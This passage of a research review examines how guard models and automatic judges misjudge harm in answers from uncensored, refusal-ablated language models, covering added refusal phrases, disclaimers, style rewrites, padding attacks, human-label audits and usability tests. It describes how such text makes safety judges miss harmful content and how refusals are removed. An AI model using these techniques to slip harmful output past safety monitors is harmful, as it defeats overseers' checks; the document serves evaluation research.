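The results across guards fit the training-data explanation. The guards trained on the two lopsided datasets show a clear effect, while the two Aegis2 guards stay close to their controls. But these guards also differ in their underlying models and design, and Feng and colleagues did not train otherwise identical guards on both kinds of data. Meta and Alibaba haven't disclosed the training data mix for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, so the explanation is harder to check for those two guards.

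A guard's failure rate also depends on the test. Across six settings, the rate ranged from 2.8% to 23.9% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 18.9% to 59.4% for WildGuard. Feng and colleagues report neutral controls for only one of those settings, so it isn't clear how much of the higher rates comes from adding any sentence, whatever its content.

WildGuard's separate refusal label doesn't reliably identify answers where added refusal language changed the harm verdict. The refusal label stayed the same in 38% of these cases for WildGuard and 81% for Qwen3Guard 8B.

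### Repairing the guards

Feng and colleagues then searched seven of the guards, leaving out the two trained on Aegis2, for the components that produced these failures. When they switched off a small set of components in each guard, without retraining it, the mean failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. On BeaverTails, a dataset they hadn't used in the repair, it fell from 17.0% to 4.0%.

The average F1 score on unaltered answers barely changed, from 75.3% before the repair to 75.0% after, but some guards changed in how readily they flag an answer. Llama Guard 3 8B's sensitivity rose from 62% to 77%, while its published scores imply that precision fell from about 83% to 71%. A repaired guard can therefore give a different guard-unsafe rate even on answers with no refusal language, so its rates aren't comparable with the original guard's.

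### Refusals, disclaimers and warnings have different effects

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of additions in *Style Over Substance*. They took 300 harmful replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks on models and the models' replies, and ran eight judges on each reply with and without an added passage. For most of the judges, they also measured how often the verdict changed on identical text.

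GPT-4o mini reversed 19.9% of its correct unsafe verdicts when a token refusal was added to the response, compared with 0.5% when it judged the unchanged response again. Llama Guard 4 reversed 8.3% after the same addition. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 0.4% and OpenAI's guard gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reversed 0.3%, both within their ordinary variation.

GPT-4o mini's reversal rate depended heavily on its instructions. The rate was 19.9% with the original grading prompt, even though that prompt included a warning that a reply which refuses and then gives operational detail is unsafe. A shorter prompt, with instructions to ignore tone and grade only actionable harmful content, cut the rate to 1.7%.

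Other additions affected Llama Guard 4 differently. From the published counts, its guard-unsafe rate on the 300 harmful replies works out as follows.

| Addition to the same 300 harmful replies | Llama Guard 4's unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Token refusal | 85% |
| False claim of an educational purpose | 81% |
| Moralising warning | 98% |

The warning raised the rate because the guard flagged 16 harmful replies it had previously missed and still caught all those it had flagged before. A disclaimer had a small opposite effect on Llama Guard 4, reversing 2.2% of its correct verdicts. With Claude, a disclaimer led to 10 new correct flags and no losses. Disclaimers therefore do not always make harmful answers look safe. A sentence that declines the request is much more likely to mislead a susceptible judge than one that only disapproves of it.

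Running the guard again doesn't help. Llama Guard 4 passed nearly all of the affected replies on each of three repeats.

The size of the effect also depended on which model wrote the reply. Token refusals reversed 39% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts on replies from Vicuna 13B, an open-weight model, but 8% of those on replies from GPT-4.

Most of the changed verdicts seem to be mistakes. Two human labellers checked 100 of them and confirmed 90 as judge errors. The other ten were supposed refusals that contained harmful content. This check is weaker evidence about guard models because 51 of the 100 verdicts came from a keyword judge and one of the labellers was an author of the study.

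### What this could mean for uncensored models

An uncensored model's responses may still sound like refusals after it has stopped refusing, as those of the altered Qwen 72B did in the study by Arditi and colleagues. Other models do something similar, and *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, has a category for responses that nominally decline but still give material help.

If a guard labels some of these answers safe because of the refusal, the guard-unsafe rate will be too low. A second edit that removed only the refusal language could then raise the rate, making the model appear more harmful even though its answers had the same harmful content. This is an inference, since neither Feng and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues compared an original model with its uncensored version.

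A hypothetical example gives an idea of the size. Suppose that 80% of the answers from each of two uncensored models are harmful, and that one of the models puts refusal language in 40% of its harmful answers. If the language lowers the guard's sensitivity on those answers by 37.7 percentage points, as it could with WildGuard, the rate for that model falls by

$$0.80\times0.40\times0.377 \approx 0.12$$

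or 12 points. With a loss of 5.6 points, the figure for Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, the rate falls by less than two.

The 40% in this example is invented, and the experiments can't provide a real figure. Researchers added refusal language to every altered answer, so they showed that this language causes errors but not how often the errors occur in ordinary output.

The problem may be limited for Llama Guard 3. In Wan and colleagues' ablation test, it flagged at least 145 answers that contained a phrase from the refusal list, although not all of those phrases were real refusals.

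In a direct test, researchers would take an uncensored model's answers, delete only the refusals and disclaimers, and run the same guard on both versions. The difference in how often the guard flagged each version would reflect both how common such language is and how strongly the guard responds to it. Human labellers would need to check that the deletions hadn't removed anything that made an answer less harmful, such as a correction.

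They would also need a rule for answers that both refuse and help. Under the rubric for *TAF-MED* (2026), a test of conversations about self-treatment, a warning or disclaimer doesn't cancel actionable guidance in the same response. Without such a rule, people can disagree too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes disputed examples from BeaverTails and WildGuard, and attributes some of the disagreement to unclear policy on answers that decline a request but show the user how to search for the information.

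### Rewriting the whole answer in another style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed the style of entire answers. A language model rewrote 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The share of harmful answers was therefore about 50% in every style. The published error rates imply these unsafe rates:

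| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 55% | 51% | 48% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 30% | 31% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54% | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| WildGuard | 55% | 54% | 54% | 47% |

The HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 differ by one point on the original answers and by 19 points on the stories. The gap widens because, on the stories, the HarmBench classifier misses more harmful answers and Llama Guard 3 flags slightly more harmless ones. An uncensored model that tends to answer with fiction could therefore look less harmful under the HarmBench classifier and more harmful under Llama Guard 3.

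The sample is small. The HarmBench classifier's misses rose substantially, from 6 of the 50 harmful originals to 18 of the harmful stories, but WildGuard's rose only from one to six. Rewriting is also a less controlled change than adding a sentence. The human check shows that the stories kept their safe or unsafe labels, but a harmful story could still contain less usable detail than the original.

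Adding harmless text can also make a judge miss harmful content. When Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless passage to each answer, WildGuard classified all 50 harmful answers as safe. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 94% as they made the passage longer. These were deliberate attacks on the judge, so the results don't measure the error rate on answers that are merely long.

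Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, studied a different kind of judgment, in which a language model chooses the safer of two answers. They tested whether apologies, citations, offers of other help and extra length sway that choice. They suspected apologies might because models often apologise when they refuse an unsafe request, so an apology usually goes with a safe answer. Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about guards.

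Results from paired choices can't be converted into changes in a guard-unsafe rate. A judge might class two answers as unsafe and still choose the one with an apology, and a guard with the same bias could flag both. Conversely, an apology might move one answer across a guard's threshold without changing which answer a judge chooses.

### Damaged text

Removing refusals can also make a guard model's task harder by damaging the output. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, studied models that apply one block of parameters several times in a row. An operator can save computing power by running fewer repetitions, or loops. With fewer loops, the model refuses less and sometimes writes badly repetitive text, though it isn't an uncensored model because its parameters are unchanged.

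One experiment tested three versions of a model called Ouro on 260 harmful requests, at one to four loops, and scored the answers with Qwen3Guard 4B and 8B. It excluded as broken text any answer in which more than 25% of three-word sequences were repeats or more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. The two guards' verdicts agreed least at one loop.

| Model at one loop | Answers kept by the filter | Harmful according to 4B | Harmful according to 8B | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
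|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 58.5% | 27.0% | 22.4% | 92.8% | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | 37.7% | 62.2% | 46.9% | 82.7% | 0.66 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 96.2% | 34.4% | 20.4% | 85.2% | 0.64 |

At four loops, agreement was between 98.5% and 99.6%. Azizi and colleagues conclude that judges are least reliable on degraded text. That is plausible, but agreement may also be lower at one loop because fewer of those answers are refusals, which are the easiest to classify.

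Results from the 2.6B model support the second explanation. Nearly all of its one-loop answers passed the filter, yet the guards agreed on only 85% of them. The published figures also allow a direct comparison for the 1.4B Thinking model, where the guards agreed on about 80% of the broken answers and 83% of the others. With 98 answers in the smaller group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

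Broken text can still account for much of a guard-unsafe rate. At one loop, 58% of the 1.4B Thinking model's answers flagged by the 4B guard had failed the filter. Removing the broken answers raised this model's rate from 55.8% to 62.2%, because the guard flagged a smaller share of them than of the other answers. For the plain 1.4B model, the same filter lowered the rate from 35.0% to 27.0%. The filter detects repetition and doesn't assess content, so some of the rejected answers may still contain usable information.

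Damaging a model can also make it appear safer. As a comparison, Azizi and colleagues removed most of the layers from an ordinary model, Qwen3 1.7B, until it solved none of 120 school maths problems. They describe it as neither refusing nor helping, but their scoring, which combined the 4B guard's verdict with a check for refusal phrases, counted 95% of its answers to harmful requests and 99% of its answers to harmless ones as refusals. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gives a similar warning about Llama Guard 3. Pushing a model's internal activity too hard towards refusal produced degenerate text, so a fall in attack success could mean that the model had stopped writing coherently rather than started to refuse.

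## Human checks of automatic verdicts

When two guards disagree about an answer, a person has to read the answer to find out which guard is right. Researchers have rarely done this for uncensored models. Nobody labelled the ablated answers in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, and Young compared WildGuard with a keyword count without human labels.

Two studies collected human labels for answers from models with their refusals removed, and in both the best automatic judges did well. A much larger study of ordinary models found that automatic judges performed close to chance. The results conflict mostly because the studies had people label different answers and decide different questions.

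### Models with their refusals removed

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* studies models that rely only partly, or not at all, on attention, the mechanism most language models use to pass information between words. The researchers removed the refusal direction from several of these models and scored the answers with Llama Guard 3. Two raters then labelled 300 answers from across the experiments. Each rater saw only the request and the answer, and judged whether the answer meaningfully helped with the harmful request, whether it was a refusal and whether it was coherent.

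The two raters agreed on whether an answer gave meaningful help for 89% of the answers (kappa 0.80). The researchers excluded the 34 answers on which the raters disagreed. They had stored individual judge verdicts for only 97 of the remaining answers, all from a model called Falcon-Mamba. On these, Llama Guard 3 matched the raters 94.8% of the time (kappa 0.90). All five of its errors were answers that it flagged but both raters considered safe.

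ShieldGemma had a kappa of 0.74, which corresponds to about 12 or 13 errors. Ten of these were harmful answers that it labeled safe. On the same answers, Llama Guard 3 slightly overestimates the rate of harmful answers, while ShieldGemma underestimates it.

The 97 answers are an easier test than they appear. At least 38 of them seem to come from two conditions that don't involve removing refusals. The raters found all 20 answers harmful when a prompt attack worked on an intact Falcon-Mamba, and none of 18 harmful when a defence stopped the attack. That leaves at most 59 answers from a model with its refusals removed, and the paper doesn't give the actual number.

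Excluding disputed answers also makes the guard look more accurate. Llama Guard 3 agreed with the raters' consensus better than the raters agreed with each other, which is possible because the hardest answers had been removed. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. With five false alarms and no misses, a kappa of 0.90 on 97 answers means the guard flagged between 45 and 57 of them. But the paper reports 67 flagged answers, so the raters probably disagreed on at least ten of those 67. If the guard flagged 57 of the 97, its precision was 91%, but it would drop to 78% if the ten disputed answers were all harmless.

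The raters' labels for another model, RWKV-6, are less reassuring. As a control, the researchers removed a random direction from this model instead of the refusal direction.

| Edit to RWKV-6 | Unsafe according to Llama Guard 3 | Harmful according to both raters |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction removed | 54.7% | 60.7% (17 of 28) |
| Random direction removed | 32.3% | 5.9% (1 of 17) |

The raters' 5.9% comes from only seventeen answers, but the upper limit of its 95% interval is about 27%, so chance is unlikely to explain the guard's 32.3%. Removing the refusal direction instead of a random one raised the rate by 22 points in the guard's verdicts and by 55 points in the raters'. The researchers acknowledge that they measured the guard's accuracy only on Falcon-Mamba and assumed it was the same for the other models.

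In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared ten open-weight models with an edited version of each. Two annotators read the answers of all 20 systems to ten requests, five harmful and five harmless, and labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They agreed on 195 of the 200 answers.

ChatGPT-5's refusal counts correlated with the human annotators' counts at about 0.98, GLM-4's at 0.79 and a phrase list's at 0.75. Counts from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, correlated negatively. These correlations compare counts for each system, not verdicts on individual answers, so a judge that mistakes one refusal for help and one helpful answer for a refusal still gets the same count as the annotators. The result supports using ChatGPT-5 to count refusals, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT-5 can recognise harm, because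 nobody labelled harm.

Agnihotri and colleagues report that the phrase list mistook stock disclaimers in harmless answers for refusals, and that smaller open-weight judges often missed refusals that were indirect or came with partial help. When models judged one another's answers, several counted fewer refusals than ChatGPT-5 did once the answering model had been edited. A judge's errors on an original model may therefore be a poor guide to its errors on the uncensored version.

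### Judges close to guessing

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reached a much bleaker conclusion. The study tested four unedited open-weight models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, on 100 HarmBench requests. It used four attacks and also sent the plain requests repeatedly. A fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT scored every answer from 0 to 1. People labelled only the answers that scored above 0.5, using a scale from 1 to 5 on which 3 or more counted as harmful.

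The label figures in *A Coin Flip for Safety* need checking before anyone quotes them. The abstract gives a total of 6,642 labels, but one passage in the text gives 6,442. The abstract is correct, since the researchers labelled 2,370 answers and hired labellers did another 4,272. The paper also swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless answers. The 1,437 harmful answers are 22% of the total, and the 5,205 harmless ones are 78%.

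The error is in the percentages, not the counts. The paper reports that each step up the scale has fewer answers than the one below it. The three harmful levels can therefore hold at most one and a half times as many answers as the two harmless ones, so the split cannot be 5,205 harmful and 1,437 harmless. It must be the reverse, which means people considered only 22% of the flagged answers harmful (1,437 of 6,642).

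The researchers then tested four other judges: Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier, Aegis Guard and JailJudge, which specialises in attacks on models. They chose 2,746 of the labelled answers so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack. A judge that guessed would be right half the time. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B.

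A badly chosen threshold doesn't explain these results. The researchers also calculated the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

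Agreement between the judges was no guarantee of accuracy. The researchers measured it with a concordance score,

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of judges that call an answer harmful. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split 0.19 and an even split 0. On several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on answers that all the others had got wrong. If the judges made independent errors, its accuracy would have stayed near 54%.

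### What the precision correction leaves out

When an attack makes many attempts, a judge's rare false alarms can make it appear successful. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. Evaluations normally count the request as a success if the judge flags any of the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would flag about ten out of 10,000, even if the model never produced anything harmful.

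The researchers therefore multiply each attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision. In their main example, Best-of-N has the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction removes false alarms but does not add back harm the judge missed, so a corrected per-answer rate equals the true rate multiplied by the judge's sensitivity.

The size of this omission is unknown because nobody labelled the unflagged answers. The researchers explain that most unflagged answers from an intact model are plain refusals, so labelling them would take a lot of work and reveal little. That reasoning is weaker for an uncensored model, because it produces fewer unflagged answers and a larger share of them may contain harm.

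The correction suits a judge that flags too much. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with the majority vote of human labellers on 596 answers to HarmBench requests. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 83.5% and a sensitivity of 97.4%, so the correction would bring its rate to within 3% of the true one. Three prompted language models mainly missed harm, so their rates were already too low, and multiplying by precision could only lower them further.

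The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged answers per request before counting it as a success. With a precision of 22%, a single flagged answer has a 22% chance of being harmful. If the judge's errors were independent, the chance that at least one answer is harmful would rise to 71% with five flagged answers and 92% with ten. Flagged answers to the same request probably resemble each other, so the true gain is likely to be smaller.

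### Why the results conflict

The way test answers are selected can make a reasonably good judge look useless. A hypothetical judge catches 90% of harmful answers, but it also flags 80% of deceptive harmless answers (those that sound harmful) and 1% of plain refusals and other easy cases. The table shows this judge's results on three sets of answers. The middle column imitates the design of *A Coin Flip for Safety* by assuming that an earlier judge has removed every easy case and that half of the remaining answers are harmful.

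| | Original model under attack | Answers that an earlier judge flagged | Uncensored model, plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 | 90 | 800 |
| Deceptive harmless answers | 90 | 90 | 150 |
| Easy harmless answers | 810 | 0 | 50 |
| **Accuracy** | **91%** | **55%** | **80%** |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Precision | 53% | 53% | 86% |
| Specificity | 91% | 20% | 40% |
| Share flagged | 17% | 85% | 84% |
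| Share truly harmful | 10% | 50% | 80% |

The judge behaves identically in all three columns. Its accuracy falls from 91% to 55% because the sample no longer contains the easily recognised refusals.

An October 2026 audit of WildGuard shows the same effect in real data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,200 answers from 15 small models, deliberately drawing 40% of the sample from answers on which WildGuard and Qwen3Guard disagreed. WildGuard's accuracy was 75.8% on the raw sample and 88.0% after they weighted the answers to represent all the models' output.

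The near-chance results show that judges do very poorly on answers that another judge has already misclassified. They don't mean that a guard's verdicts on a whole set of answers are random. Strange text from the attacks can't be the whole reason for the poor results, because some of the misclassified answers are responses to plain requests.

### An audit with four labels

Chang and colleagues' main experiment tests whether the same attacks succeed against models trained in the same way. They count an attack as successful if WildGuard classifies the answer as a non-refusal. To check these classifications, two of the researchers labelled answers as refusal, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance or incoherent.

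In one round, annotators labeled 400 answers from 150 safety-trained models with a billion parameters each. All the requests were harmful and placed inside jailbreak prompts. WildGuard classified 54.9% of the answers as successful attacks, while the annotators classified 29.7% that way. Its precision was 53% and its sensitivity 98%. In another round, with 1,200 answers from four models, WildGuard misclassified 212 refusals as compliance and only ten compliant answers as refusals. Different definitions don't explain this, since WildGuard's definition of refusal includes answers that redirect the user.

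The four labels separate outcomes that a binary label merges. Suppose an uncensored model's 100 responses consist of 5 refusals, 60 harmful answers, 25 harmless attempts and 10 incoherent responses. A perfect binary judge would give a rate of 95% if it counted non-refusals and 60% if it counted harmful answers, but neither rate would distinguish the incoherent responses from the harmless attempts.

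Chang and colleagues also used the precision correction. Their labels include unflagged answers, so the harmful answers that the correction leaves out can be counted. Multiplying the 54.9% of answers that WildGuard flagged by its precision of 52.8% gives 29.0%, while the annotators judged 29.7% harmful. The difference of 0.7 percentage points comes from harmful answers that WildGuard missed.

Precision was less stable. For one set of attack prompts, it was 60% on the 12 models in an earlier round and 48% on the 150 models tested later. Using the earlier figure for the later models would make their corrected rate about a quarter too high.

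Agreement between guards was more informative in the 15-model audit than in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. When WildGuard and Qwen3Guard gave the same verdict, it matched the human label more than 91% of the time. When they disagreed, Qwen3Guard was right in about 60% of cases. The audit's sample included harmless requests and plain refusals, which probably made agreement a better sign of accuracy.

### How close the checks come to an uncensored model

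*SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that take audio as input, also checks its automatic judge against human labels. Annotators labelled 500 answers without knowing the model, the defence or the judge's verdict. The judge, a prompted language model, flagged 226 answers, 43 of which the annotators had labelled safe, and missed 3 of the 186 they had labelled unsafe. It tended to flag answers on dangerous topics even when they contained nothing dangerous.

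| Check | Judge | Answers | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | Llama Guard 3 | 97 | about 90% | 100% |
| Gao | Trained classifier | 596 | 84% | 97% |
| *SARSteer* | Prompted language model | 500 | 81% | 98% |
| Chang and colleagues, four models | WildGuard's refusal label | 1,148 | 61% | 97% |
| Chang and colleagues, 150 models | WildGuard's refusal label | 383 | 53% | 98% |
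| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | StrongREJECT | 6,642 | 22% | unknown |

(The two rounds by Chang and colleagues have fewer answers here than people labelled, because the figures leave out some incoherent or differently generated ones.)

These judges had high sensitivity wherever it was measured, and nearly all of the uncertainty is about false alarms. ShieldGemma and the prompted models in Gao's test don't fit this pattern. The precision figures can't be used to rank the judges, because precision depends on how many harmful answers a sample contains.

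None of the rows represents an uncensored model answering plain requests. Some of the 97 answers from Falcon-Mamba may come close, but the paper doesn't separate them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested plain requests, but on intact models. Their flagged answers are exceptions among many refusals, whereas an uncensored model complies with most requests.

The last column of the hypothetical table is a rough guide to what one might expect. The judge flags 84% of the uncensored model's answers when 80% are harmful, so the overall rate is nearly right. However, it also flags 60% of the harmless answers. Its verdicts could support the claim that removing refusals greatly increased harmful output, but they would be a poor way to tell which answers are harmless or which of two uncensored models is less harmful.

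A judge that over-counts harm can make the difference between two rates look larger or smaller, depending on where its false alarms fall. *SARSteer* argues that its defence works even better than the measured rates indicate, because nearly all of its judge's errors are false alarms. That follows only if false alarms inflate the rate with the defence more than the rate without it. On RWKV-6, the false alarms were concentrated in the control, so they made the effect of removing refusals look smaller. If they were concentrated in an uncensored model's jokes and useless answers, they would make the effect look larger.

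### Disagreement among raters

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one annotator labelled 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Kappa between the judge and the annotator was 0.86 for unsafe compliance and 0.91 for refusal. This is excellent agreement with one person, but it doesn't show whether a second person would have labelled the answers the same way.

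The two annotators in the study by Chang and colleagues labelled some answers very differently. Their kappa for refusal was 0.77 in the audits of 15 and 150 models, and 0.65 in the round that covered 1,200 answers from four models. In that round, one annotator labelled 114 answers as non-harmful compliance and the other labelled 322. On 152 answers, one chose "refusal" and the other chose "non-harmful compliance". The annotator who used "non-harmful compliance" less often chose "refusal" for 145 of those answers.

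Discussion doesn't necessarily remove a difference like that. The annotators settled all 332 of their disagreements together, and the final label matched one annotator's label 214 times and the other's 102 times. The annotator whose label prevailed more often had registered the study's predictions in advance. Neither annotator saw the judge's verdicts, but during the discussion they knew whose label was whose. Chang and colleagues report these details, and each annotator's separate labels support their main finding. Few studies publish enough detail to check this.

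Some disagreements have identifiable causes. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two doctoral researchers in computer science disagreed about how severe a description was, and about answers that declined to help but supplied other harmful content. The researchers note that even people need context to decide whether some of the material is harmful. More training in applying the label wouldn't supply that context.

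Agreement also depends on the number of categories. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 answers as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs with a kappa of 0.64. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", raised kappa only to 0.67. The researchers attribute many of the differences to borderline cases, but the small rise suggests that many others were more serious.

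*IndicSafeEval* (2026) found higher agreement between people and an automatic judge after reducing a five-point harm scale to safe or unsafe. Its researchers take this as support for automatic judging. But merging categories also removes disagreements about severity. A person and the judge may both call an answer unsafe but differ on whether it is mildly objectionable or dangerous. The annotators also used the judge's own scoring guidelines, so their agreement with it can't show whether those guidelines identify harm.

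Expertise would help with only some of these judgments. The hired labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to pass a quiz of ten answers, and the researchers reviewed 90 of their labels and agreed with 95% of them. The quiz was adequate preparation because the labels record whether a model tried to comply. The guide that Chang and colleagues used for their later labels similarly counts an attempt at a harmful request as harmful compliance even if it helps little. A chemist would have no advantage in applying that rule, because it doesn't depend on whether the chemistry is right.

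## Tests of whether the answers are usable

A dangerous answer has to be correct to be usable, and a guard model can't test whether it is. Suppose two uncensored models explain how to open the lock on someone else's bicycle, one with a method that works and the other with a tool that doesn't exist. Under Meta's hazard list, a guard model should label both answers unsafe because both encourage theft.

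To tell usable answers from unusable ones, some researchers ask a judge to grade the quality of each answer. Others check answers against expert references or test the model's knowledge separately.

### Grading quality as well as refusal

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced the StrongREJECT judge in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* because they doubted the high success rates that other researchers reported for jailbreaks. One study had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 by only translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent.

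Their judge is a language model that reads the request and the answer. It decides whether the answer refuses, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer rated 1 for both specificity and convincingness. A compliant answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1)/2, or 0.875.

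Five hired labellers rated 1,361 answers, and Souly and colleagues compared their median ratings with the scores of nine judges on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, a phrase list overstated the success of attacks by 0.48, and OpenAI's moderation service understated it by 0.16. StrongREJECT, which grades the quality of answers, and the HarmBench classifier, which gives a yes or no, both overstated it by 0.01. Grading quality helped more on the answers that the labellers had rated above zero, where StrongREJECT's average error was 0.20 and the HarmBench classifier's was 0.24.

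Souly and colleagues suspected that the other judges scored too high because prompt attacks make a model less capable as well as more willing to answer. To separate the two effects, they used Dolphin, an uncensored version of Mixtral. Dolphin answers harmful requests even without an attack, so an attack can change only the quality of its answers. They ran 37 attacks, and those that made three ordinary models most willing to answer tended to lower Dolphin's score. The same attacks also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 harmless exam questions.

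This finding doesn't carry over directly to uncensored models, because people can send them requests without using an attack. Removing refusals may also harm quality, but that is a separate question.

StrongREJECT is also a weak test of usability because its judge does not score correctness. The grading prompt, which Nguyen and colleagues reproduce, has the judge mention errors in its reasoning, but it also includes the instruction to "err on the side of giving higher scores". A detailed and fluent invention could therefore get full marks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a modified version that replaces convincingness with correctness, scored from 1 if someone who followed the answer would almost certainly fail to 5 if they would almost certainly succeed. This is a much better test of usability, although it is limited by the judge's own knowledge.

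Even a correct answer may add little harm. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, partly so that publishing the models' answers would be safe.

### Answers that sound harmful and are false

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, made an early attempt to check content. They argued that many supposed successes were hallucinations, meaning text that is false, incoherent or irrelevant. Their evaluation, BABYBLUE, starts with the HarmBench classifier, then filters out incoherent answers and answers that ignore details in the request. Depending on the subject, it also runs code in an isolated environment, compares technical instructions with expert-written references, or scores harassment for toxicity.

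In one example, a model gave a precise temperature for a step in making an explosive. The figure was wrong, and BABYBLUE rejected the answer because it contradicted the reference.

Experts also reviewed 200 answers and considered 90 of them malicious.

| Judge | Answers flagged | Malicious answers among them | Malicious answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench's phrase list | 95 | 40 | 50 |
| HarmBench classifier | 110 | 70 | 20 |
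| BABYBLUE | 79 | 68 | 22 |

BABYBLUE is clearly the best at picking out malicious answers. Yet the phrase list comes closest to the true rate of 45%, with 47.5%, although it misclassifies 105 of the 200 answers. Its mistakes happen to cancel. (All the counts for the phrase list and the HarmBench classifier are multiples of five, so Mei and colleagues may have rounded them.)

The checks made a larger difference under a prompt attack than on plain requests. For Mistral 7B Instruct, under a version of the GCG attack, the HarmBench classifier gave a success rate of 50% and BABYBLUE gave 20%. Both gave 15% on plain requests. For Vicuna 7B, HarmBench and BABYBLUE gave 65% and 23% under the attack, and 12% and 10% on plain requests.

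That is mildly reassuring for anyone who measures uncensored models with plain requests, since fewer of the flagged answers may lack usable content. But Mistral and Vicuna refused some requests. A model that never refuses also attempts the harder ones, which it may get wrong more often.

Checking facts this way requires an expert reference for each request. Where none existed, Mei and colleagues had a model check the answer against its own knowledge. They used an uncensored model because ordinary models often avoid dangerous subjects. They acknowledge that this checker can be wrong too.

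### Multiplying knowledge by compliance

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) avoid grading dangerous answers for accuracy. They write that an ideal benchmark would pair realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they know of none, and publishing one could be a security risk.

Instead they measure knowledge and willingness separately. Knowledge is accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves. Willingness is the compliance rate on another 1,111 open-ended questions that are dangerous, with StrongREJECT as the judge. The product of the two is the model's "effective dangerous capabilities":

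$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy}\times\text{compliance rate}$$

To measure accuracy, the researchers treat the model's answer as whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it assigns the highest probability. This measures the model's knowledge even if it would refuse to answer the question.

In a hypothetical example, two uncensored models comply with 95% of dangerous requests, but their accuracies are 0.70 and 0.30. A third model complies just as often, but its answers are random guesses.

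| | Stronger model | Weaker model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Product | 0.665 | 0.285 | 0.238 |
| Product without lucky guesses | 0.570 | 0.063 | 0 |

A judge of compliance would rate all three the same. The product separates them, but it flatters the weaker model, because guessing on a four-choice test gives an accuracy of 0.25. The last row corrects for this by replacing accuracy $a$ with

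$$\frac{a-0.25}{1-0.25}$$

on the assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the four choices. The stronger model then scores nine times as high as the weaker one, instead of a little over twice as high.

### Results by model size

Dombrowski and colleagues tested models from two families before and after removing their safeguards. The table gives their published accuracy and compliance figures for biology under refusal-direction ablation, and the product of the two.

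| Model | Accuracy after ablation | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
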